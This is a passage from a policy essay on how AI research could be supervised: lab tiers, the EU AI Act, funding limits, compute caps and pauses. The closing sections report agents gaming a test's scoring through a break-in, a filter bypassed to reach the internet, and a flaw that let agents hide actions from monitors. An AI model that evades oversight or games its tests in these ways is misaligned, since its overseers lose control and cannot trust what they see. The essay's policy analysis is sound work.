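Compliance seems to have been good but not perfect, which gives some support to Yampolskiy and Fox's claim that scientists kept to the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval, and lost federal grants as a result. The penalty worked because Cline depended on public money. For companies that took no public money, the guidelines were voluntary. Congress debated bills to bind these companies but passed none.

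The tiers could transfer to AI fairly directly. They reserve scarce national expertise for the few hardest cases, and a local committee knows the laboratory's people and equipment. The guidelines also require the local committee to include at least two members from outside the institution, and a company could do the same.

Containment transfers less well to AI. A small test model, like a weakened bacterium, can do little harm itself, but a training method that works on it may also work on a large model. Biologists also used much the same strain of *E. coli* for years, so evidence of its safety built up. AI developers replace their models within months, and a clean record for one model is little evidence that a more capable successor is safe. A regulator who relaxed the rules on the biologists' timetable would be relying on tests of models no longer in use.

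The scientists at Asilomar also accepted limits before there was much of a gene-splicing industry, whereas AI companies would be accepting limits on their main business. Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, opened the year after Asilomar.

### Supervision as it stands in October 2026

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest binding law on AI, regulates products. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so officials may hear of a model before it is finished. The provider must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

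The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the market. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

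The Act barely covers research. It exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and development done before a product goes on the market. The training team would have no duties under it. If the company later used the method in a large commercial model, it would have to evaluate that model, but no EU regulator would have reviewed the method.

US state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties, but the law gives no official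 a veto over training or release. Under New York's RAISE Act, registration of developers begins in November 2026 and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which can test whether a developer's practice matches its paperwork.

Federal supervision remains voluntary. Model sharing under the June 2026 executive order comes too late to affect research. On 29 September, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could cover work that never becomes a product, but the accord is not legally enforceable,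 as NDTV Profit notes in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

Binding law in Europe and the United States deals mostly with finished models, and the AI companies' own pledges come closest to supervising research. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator with enough access could learn of a training method while it was still an experiment, but these arrangements depend on the companies' consent.

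### Whether supervisors can be expert and independent

The people best able to judge AI research are often those who do it, which can create a conflict of interest. Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) argued that the "science court" Posner discussed alongside his board would favour policies that serve researchers' interests. The post finds Posner inconsistent, because elsewhere in the book he says scientists' readiness to dismiss the harms of their own work is a cause of recklessness. Posner also admitted that the closest existing example, a specialised patent court, had not clearly done better than ordinary courts.

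Wilson draws a similar lesson from the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator that CERN started in 2008. CERN's own scientists assessed whether it was safe, and opponents who wanted an outside review failed in one court after another. In the United States, an appeals court held that the physicist Walter Wagner had no standing to sue. Wilson proposes judges who understand science and must consider minority opinions even when nobody can test them. These judges would have to hear a minority's warning, but they would still need to decide which minority to believe.

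Others fear that experts would have too much power. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a hostile review of Posner's book. The review calls him "addicted to the rule of experts" and insists that only political negotiation can settle differences over risk. Adding experts to address the problem of competence would not satisfy this critic, and having fewer would make that problem worse.

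A board could reduce the conflict by having technical members estimate what a project might do and public members or elected officials decide how much risk to accept. Parson's collider example supports this division of work, because the decision to build or cancel depended partly on judgements about the value of knowledge, on which physicists have no special authority. The division would be less clear for AGI, because technical members would disagree about the estimates too.

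Mises Daily objects to government itself as the supervisor. Its libertarian attack on Posner's "statist" solutions, which include a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of each project, presents the state as the greatest catastrophe of all. Even people who don't share that view may worry that officials will restrain private AI research while continuing their own. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Extending supervision to government laboratories would remedy this, but governments have so far been reluctant to do it.

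### Delay

Besides holding up harmless projects, supervision may come late. Mark and Scher warn that US administrative procedure may be so slow that rules are out of date when they take effect. An agency could not act faster on its own authority, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that AI licensing needs new legislation, which also takes time.

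Tiers like the NIH's could spare most researchers the wait. A law could also set a deadline, say thirty days, after which a low-risk project could start without the committee's reply but a high-risk project could not. The most ambitious projects would still be delayed, including some that turn out to be safe. The harm from these delays has to be weighed against the benefit of giving reviewers time to find out whether the work is dangerous.

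Waiting for an accident before creating a supervisor is slower still. Mark and Scher point out that the Federal Aviation Administration was created in response to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The aviation industry could survive its accidents and learn from them, but Mark and Scher doubt that this would be possible with a system more intelligent than people.

### Industry capture

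Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that lobbying strongly affects legislation and that established interests would gain from either speeding up or slowing down AGI. A large developer might welcome strict licences, since it can pay for lawyers and safety staff that a smaller competitor can't afford. Less visibly, a regulator may come to depend on the companies for information and future employees.

Outside audits help only if the auditors are free to report bad news. Auditors have a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays them. The regulator could instead assign auditors, pay them from a levy on the industry, and bar them from working for a developer for some years afterwards. The EU, by contrast, lets the makers of many high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance.

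Sotala and Yampolskiy expect researchers to follow only the letter of the law if they privately regard the rules as a nuisance and the fears about AGI as exaggerated. That is a reason to involve researchers in writing the rules, as biologists were at Asilomar, but doing so also gives the industry more influence over the rules. I think the benefit justifies that influence when setting technical standards, but not when deciding whether to approve a project.

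### Models that never leave the company

A company can train a powerful model and keep it for its own staff, who may use it to write software or develop the next model. Rules that start at release would not cover it. Under the EU's Act, a model used purely for internal processes generally does not count as being on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The June 2026 order has the same gap, because its requirements apply before a planned release and a company may never plan one.

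An opponent of wider rules could reply that a model with a few hundred users inside one company can do less harm through customer misuse than one with millions of users outside. But restricting a model to internal use does less to prevent accidents, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated, and it does not address the fear that an AI might speed up the development of its own successors, which would happen inside the company first.

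California's law partly closes the gap by requiring large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but the developers make these assessments themselves. Embedded evaluators could check the assessments against what they see, but they would need a right of access that the company cannot withdraw, and someone outside the company with the authority to act on their warnings. The pledges of September 2026 do not legally establish either.

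## Limits on funding

Officials who have no right to inspect a laboratory may still be paying for its work, and they can withdraw that funding. Yampolskiy and Fox listed funding limits between supervision and bans but did not say whose money they meant. The phrase could mean any of four instruments.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Legal power in the United States | Who can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
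| Refusing public grants | Researchers who want federal money | An agency's discretion over its grants, within limits that Congress sets | Anyone with private, state or foreign money |
| Attaching conditions to grants | Recipients, sometimes including their privately funded work | Authority to set grant terms, subject to constitutional limits | Organisations that take no grants |
| Restricting private investment | Investors | Emergency powers for investment abroad; a new Act of Congress for investment at home | Companies that pay from their own revenue |
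| Making it an offence to finance banned work | Anyone who knowingly pays for it | A criminal statute that defines the banned work | People outside the country's jurisdiction |

Refusing a grant is the legally easiest restriction because it forbids nothing. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the government may fund one activity without funding another. An agency could therefore turn down a project on cheaper training methods without raising the prior-restraint problem that a ban on publishing the results would.

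Funding conditions can restrict research that the funder does not pay for. A university may have one laboratory on private funds and fifty on federal grants. If a condition applies to the whole university, work in the private laboratory could cost the other fifty their grants. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a Senate bill of February 2025 that would bar research grants to institutions that conduct certain virus experiments. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make health charities adopt its position on prostitution in return for AIDS funding. A condition that silenced a university's privately funded staff might fail for a similar reason.

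The United States already restricts some AI investment abroad. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and required them to report investments in developers of some smaller models. The rule is meant to keep American money and expertise from strengthening China's military, and it does not slow AI research at home. It originally rested on a law that lets the president control foreign transactions in a national emergency. Restricting domestic investment would need new legislation, like the licensing system that Mark and Scher describe.

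A financing offence has a precedent in UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires states to outlaw the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for non-state groups. The MIRI draft treaty would similarly bar funding for prohibited research. Such a law needs to be limited to people who know what their money funds, because otherwise it could cover a teacher whose pension fund holds shares in Alphabet.

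### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed experiments make dangerous viruses deadlier or more contagious so scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for. After controversy over work on H5N1 bird flu, researchers worldwide observed a voluntary moratorium for a year, until January 2013. Dutch scientists restarted within weeks, but laboratories that depended on the NIH had to wait for its new rules, the public radio station WFDD reported.

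On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. The health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (HHS, 2014) limited the pause to experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. Researchers could still study natural strains, isolated genes and computer models. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

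The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. The government halted relevant work that it funded by contract but only asked grant holders to pause, so it had less control over grants it had already awarded. It also asked researchers without federal funding to pause. KCUR (2014) reported that the pause disrupted efforts to develop a small-animal model of MERS, which scientists could use to test treatments.

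Officials planned for the pause to last 12 months, but it lasted 38, ending on 19 December 2017, when HHS introduced a new system for reviewing proposals. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the system's eight criteria, which include sound science, benefits that justify the risks, a capable laboratory, and the lack of an equally effective safer method. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch saw a loophole in the last of these. If researchers ask whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, they can be certain of the answer only by doing the dangerous experiment, so they will always meet the criterion. An AI developer could likewise say that the only way to find out whether a method works at scale is to do a very large training run.

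It is clearer that the pause delayed research than that it stopped any. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose Wisconsin laboratory had produced one of the disputed H5N1 papers, told CIDRAP that his team had been looking for important mutations in a system without live virus. After the pause he planned to propose testing them in viruses. Restoring his H5N1 funding took more than a year after the pause ended, according to PBS Wisconsin, bringing the total delay to about four years. UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments* recounts that the review panel approved two H5N1 projects, at the Wisconsin and Dutch laboratories that had started the controversy. The Dutch project suggests that a limit on American grants can also restrict researchers abroad who want them.

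It is harder to know whether research moved to other funders. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns on the issue, reports in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the government's biosecurity advisers found privately funded gain-of-function research was largely hidden. Federal review was also narrow. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the review panel had reviewed only three proposals since 2017 and that its recommendations were not binding.

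The government has since become much stricter. An executive order of May 2025 called for tighter control of "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and the NIH suspended funding for such projects the following month. The resulting policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for this research and applies to any biological agent. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions with federal life-science money must check all their life-science research against the new criteria and monitor some work that others fund. Violators may lose eligibility for up to five years. The policy thus uses federal grants to supervise research they don't pay for, but regulating laboratories with no federal money would still require new legislation.

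The wider scope has affected some surprising projects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who favours stricter control, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict in practice. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and listed exemptions, so researchers could more easily tell whether it applied to them. It is also unclear how much medicine loses when this research stops. GAO found no broad agreement on how far the research had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

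### The limit on stem-cell funding

President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research on moral grounds rather than out of fear of accidents. Researchers obtain these cells, which can develop into almost any tissue, by destroying human embryos a few days old. On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). He said there were more than 60, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Privately funded work remained legal. The policy also opened a new source of money, because the NIH had never before paid for research on human embryonic stem cells.

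Other funders soon paid for what the NIH could not. In March 2004 Douglas Melton's group at Harvard published 17 new stem-cell lines made without federal money. That November, Californians approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research over about ten years, far more than the NIH was spending on human embryonic stem cells. Lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. Many laboratories with both federal and private money bought duplicate equipment to keep federally funded work separate from privately funded work. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

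*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to estimate that US output on human embryonic stem cells after the policy was 35 to 40% below the level expected without it. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from elite universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. The limit therefore delayed American research for a few years and moved some of it to richer institutions and international teams.

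Bush's policy could still count as a success if the aim was to keep taxpayers from encouraging the destruction of more embryos, even though California and Harvard paid for new stem cell lines. Restrictions on AGI research, however, are meant to prevent a dangerous system from existing, and such a system would be just as dangerous if private investors paid for it.

### Public and private money in AI

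Grant limits suited the AI research of the early 2010s better than they suit today's. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the current boom, on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. Academics who wanted to build AGI also worked in small groups, whose projects could depend on a single grant. But some developers already had other backers. DeepMind started in 2010 with private investment, three years before Yampolskiy and Fox published their scheme.

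US civilian agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, by the government's broad count. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 240 times as much, but the figures measure different things. The companies' total includes chips and buildings that mostly serve customers, as well as Amazon's warehouses, and excludes most researchers' salaries. The federal figure excludes military and intelligence work. Even if only 1% of the companies' capital spending supported research, that would be over $7 billion, more than twice the federal amount.

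A far larger public budget would not change this much. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended raising civilian spending on AI to at least $32 billion a year, less than 5% of what the four companies planned to invest. Conditions on government contracts also have limited effect. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A leading developer would probably give up a contract of that size before it gave up its main line of research.

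Investment restrictions would have more effect, but mainly on companies that depend on outside investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars this way, whereas Alphabet and Meta can pay for research from advertising revenue. A ban on investing in AGI developers might therefore slow the independent companies and leave the largest firms with fewer competitors. To avoid this, the law would also have to restrict what a company spends on its own research, which is close to banning the research.

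Grant limits could still matter for new methods, which often need little computing. In 2022 Stanford researchers with some federal funding published FlashAttention, a way of organising memory use that companies soon adopted. It trained the older language model GPT-2 about three times as fast as a common alternative. Refusing a grant for such work would mainly remove salaries and student stipends, because the experiments would still be affordable. Each experiment in the hypothetical project on cheaper training methods used at most 10^21 FLOP, or about a month on one H100 chip, which would cost roughly $2,000 at $3 an hour.

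Some researchers who were denied funding would join AI companies. Their results would spread more slowly, because companies publish less than universities do, but outsiders would also find it harder to see what they were doing. Funding the work with conditions may be better than refusing to fund it. An agency could require advance review of risky experiments and ask the team to report any unexpectedly large gain in efficiency before publishing it.

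Governments could also restrict research through access to public computing facilities, which researchers usually have to apply to use. Britain's Isambard-AI, for example, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could reach the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about five days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly a year and a half. Access rules could therefore prevent substantial training runs on public machines, but the most capable models would still mainly be trained in the companies' own data centres.

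### Funding safe AGI instead

Some writers would use public money to change the direction of AGI research rather than to slow it. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) proposed that the United States support "friendly" AI, meaning systems that will not decide on their own to harm people. He opposed heavy regulation partly because he thought it would help hostile states. A subsidy also avoids some practical problems of a ban, because officials do not have to find secret projects and researchers who want the money have a reason to show their plans to reviewers.

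McGinnis admits that the government does not know enough to list the requirements for friendly AI, or even to define the finished product clearly. A prize would be hard to design for the same reason. He therefore prefers grants on the NIH model, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects that both advance AI and include safeguards. The programme would start small and grow once it had shown results. He also expects that the resulting AI could help governments assess other dangers, from earthquakes to new technologies.

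Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a funder that would act more like a venture capitalist. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the funder would back promising teams, cut off any that failed to make significant progress, and try to make AGI as safe as possible. Backing several teams protects against relying on a single mistaken theory of safety. But capability is easier to measure than safety, so a funder that drops slow teams could reward speed.

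McGinnis hoped that friendly AI would keep a head start and help protect people from more dangerous systems. A small grant programme could hardly maintain that lead against companies that invest hundreds of billions of dollars. He also thought that programmers could fairly easily fix an AI's indifference to people by making it weigh human values, but nobody can yet set a trained model's goals in this way. This weakens his prediction that friendly AI would stay ahead, but it strengthens the case for funding work on the problem.

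Differential progress would combine such subsidies with limits on riskier work. For AGI, safety research has to be ready before the systems that need it, so its lead over AGI development matters more than its absolute speed. If AGI were ten years away and a reliable way to control it were twelve, there would be a dangerous gap of two years. A grant that brought AGI forward by one year and the control method by two would shorten the gap to one year. A grant that brought AGI forward by two years and the control method by one would lengthen it to three, even though it also sped up safety research.

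Nobody can make such estimates reliably, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates. This method trains a model on people's judgements of its output. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT a helpful assistant, and the product's success intensified commercial competition. The method made models better at following instructions and probably also brought more money into capabilities research. People who know this history still disagree about whether the method reduced overall risk, and a grant panel in 2017 would have had even less evidence.

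The same ignorance undermines funding limits, because an official who cannot identify dangerous research cannot reliably refuse to pay for it. But some projects are easier to judge. Better protection against the theft of model weights, for example, or better ways to check whether a data centre is staying within a training limit would do little to make models more capable. A public funder could support this work first. It should be more careful with research on making models more useful, which companies already have a commercial reason to fund.

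## Compute caps and temporary pauses

A compute cap forbids training models above a set amount of computation. It would restrict companies that funding limits don't reach, because a company that needs no public money still needs chips to train its models. Governments could use a cap to enforce a temporary pause, but companies have also paused voluntarily.

### How a cap would work

Authorities would enforce a compute cap through the hardware. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, and thousands of them are hard to hide, whereas researchers can keep a new training method on a laptop. Authorities would count the existing chips, gather them in data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new ones from the factory. They could then forbid training runs above the limit, monitor runs in a set range below it, and let people keep using existing models.

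The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues measures hardware in H100 equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents and house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay in place and keep their owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

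| What the limit applies to | Amount | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training below these ceilings | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
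| Clusters of chips | Above 16 H100 equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

Restrictions can do less about existing models because developers have already published the weights of many large ones. Nobody can recall those copies, but a limit on further training would stop people from making them much more capable.

Suppose a drug company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its government would first have to report the run to the treaty's technical body and provide all the code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check the methods against an approved list, and both would have to agree in writing before training could start. This would reassure each rival about the other, but it would also let a Chinese inspector block an American medical project, or an American inspector block a Chinese one.

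The limits on clusters and on training support each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unregistered cluster would be too slow to be of much use for cheating. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at the same speed per chip could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Monthly inspections would come too late to stop such a run, which is why the draft provides for continuous monitoring.

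Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP as a cautious guess, a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, to leave room for methods to improve. Treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

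### Other proposals to restrict hardware

Proposals to restrict hardware are older than today's models. In 2012 the computer scientist Anthony Berglas suggested outlawing both AGI research and the production of more powerful computers. He later dropped the idea because he no longer believed that anyone could restrict hardware effectively. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the same year that chipmaking depends on a few very expensive factories, which governments could regulate. Berglas's doubts were reasonable when the hardware was ordinary computers. Leading developers now depend on specialised chips in very large data centres, so restrictions are more practical than they were when he dropped the idea.

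A stricter option is a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips, which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Rival states could check compliance with satellite images and electricity readings, without entering each other's data centres. Barnett and his co-authors rate the technology for verifying that a factory has closed as ready, whereas chips that report their own location still lack working prototypes. They call these ratings preliminary, and all three work at the institute that wrote the draft agreement.

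They think a production moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, provided it starts before the world has enough chips to build such a system. The world may soon have enough, since the 2025 forecasts they cite had AI computing capacity growing tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A moratorium would also stop hospitals and other harmless users from replacing worn-out chips. The milder draft agreement would let governments limit annual production so that owners could replace old chips but not stockpile new ones.

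In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation that goes into a model's output, a thousand times the draft agreement's ceiling for training. He would also limit the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer, and a cap on training alone would not restrict that.

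Aguirre's cap is higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose, partly because he would use it mainly against superintelligence. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent a dangerous AGI, and relies on liability and licensing for that instead.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

A cap limits the number of operations but not what developers can achieve with them. Suppose a government sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and lets research continue. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows 81-fold (3^4) in four years. A legal run would then match one that took 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is eight times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If efficiency instead grows sixfold every year, the four-year gain is 1,296-fold (6^4), and a legal run would match one that took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at the start, which exceeds even Aguirre's cap.

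Nobody knows the true rate. Scher and colleagues use the threefold estimate, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The last column below shows how long it would take before a run of 10^22 FLOP (about a week on 16 H100s) could match one at the original ceiling.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP matches after four years | Time until 10^22 FLOP matches the original 10^24 |
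|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP | 1.1 years |

These figures assume that past rates of improvement would continue under a cap. The rates could fall, because companies found their improvements while they could test ideas on ever larger clusters, and some improvements help only in large runs. But they could also rise, because a cap would make efficiency more valuable by leaving developers no other legal way to train a better model. Similarly, after the Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, the navies competed in building cruisers instead.

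A regulator could hold capabilities steady by repeatedly lowering the cap, but at threefold growth it would have to divide both the training ceiling and the permitted cluster size by three every year. The cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually need monitoring too, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it proved possible.

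They therefore conclude that a cap needs restrictions on research as well. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain progress for more than a few months. Steady improvement would at least give regulators time to adjust, but they might get no warning of a sudden advance on the scale of the transformer, or of an approach to AI that needs few chips. An opponent can accept all this and argue against a cap because it would require control of research, and so would affect more than a few large companies.

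### What starts a pause and what ends it

A pause can be less intrusive than a permanent cap, but only if people know when it begins, what must stop and when work may resume. Past and proposed pauses differ widely on all three.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 (not adopted) | The release of GPT-4 | All training of more powerful models | At least six months, for agreeing on safety rules |
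| Anthropic's pledge, dropped in February 2026 | A lack of adequate safeguards | Anthropic's own development | Adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Some training of its latest models | OpenAI's own decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent's escape onto the internet | Most work on its most capable models | Repairs and security tests |
| The MIRI draft agreement (not adopted) | Entry into force | Large training runs and restricted research worldwide | Evidence that superintelligence can be made safe |

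The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Aguirre co-founded, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It did not define power, but the institute suggested measuring it by training compute.

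No laboratory announced such a pause. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could therefore have promised to comply for a while without changing its plans, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the promise had changed anything. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Bill Gates, who did not sign, doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now MIRI, thought six months was far too short. The letter brought the risks of AI to politicians' attention, but a year later the Future of Life Institute itself observed that companies were investing heavily in training even larger systems.

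Anthropic made a more specific promise in 2023, to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A finding of danger, rather than a date, would trigger the pause. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This position has some logic, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But competitors are most likely to be close behind when the whole industry is moving fast, which may also be when a pause is most needed.

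### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses of 2026

Five months later the Hugging Face break-in led to actual pauses. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack of 11 to 13 July with OpenAI's cooperation and published its findings in August. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, which shows that a pause triggered by an accident depends on someone noticing the accident.

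OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. The pause may have made the work safer, but it did not delay the product for long.

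On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. These measures came half a year after Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, and they covered only the work that had proved hardest to contain.

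OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved software tools.

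OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, resuming training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

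OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough, and it disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. A better arrangement would let an outside body confirm the repairs before training resumed, as an aviation regulator does before a grounded aircraft flies again.

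Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the week before OpenAI's September incident, asks for something more lasting than these pauses. It calls for outside evaluators, for AI companies to coordinate the pace of their progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but the other two steps need its rivals. Altman agreed that developers should pace the frontier, and Musk also endorsed the essay. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together and pointed to his own company's delay of a model. Companies that agree to slow their products also risk breaking competition law, so even willing ones may need a government's permission.

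### A jump when the pause ends

Critics of pauses worry about a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that developers could use all at once. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years but leave chip production and research alone. If capacity grew tenfold in that time, in line with the 2025 forecasts, and efficiency tripled each year, developers would return with ten times the hardware and methods nine times as efficient. Their first large runs could be equivalent to using 90 times as much compute as the last runs before the pause, with the methods of that time. Without a pause, developers might have reached the same point in smaller steps, with a chance to find problems along the way.

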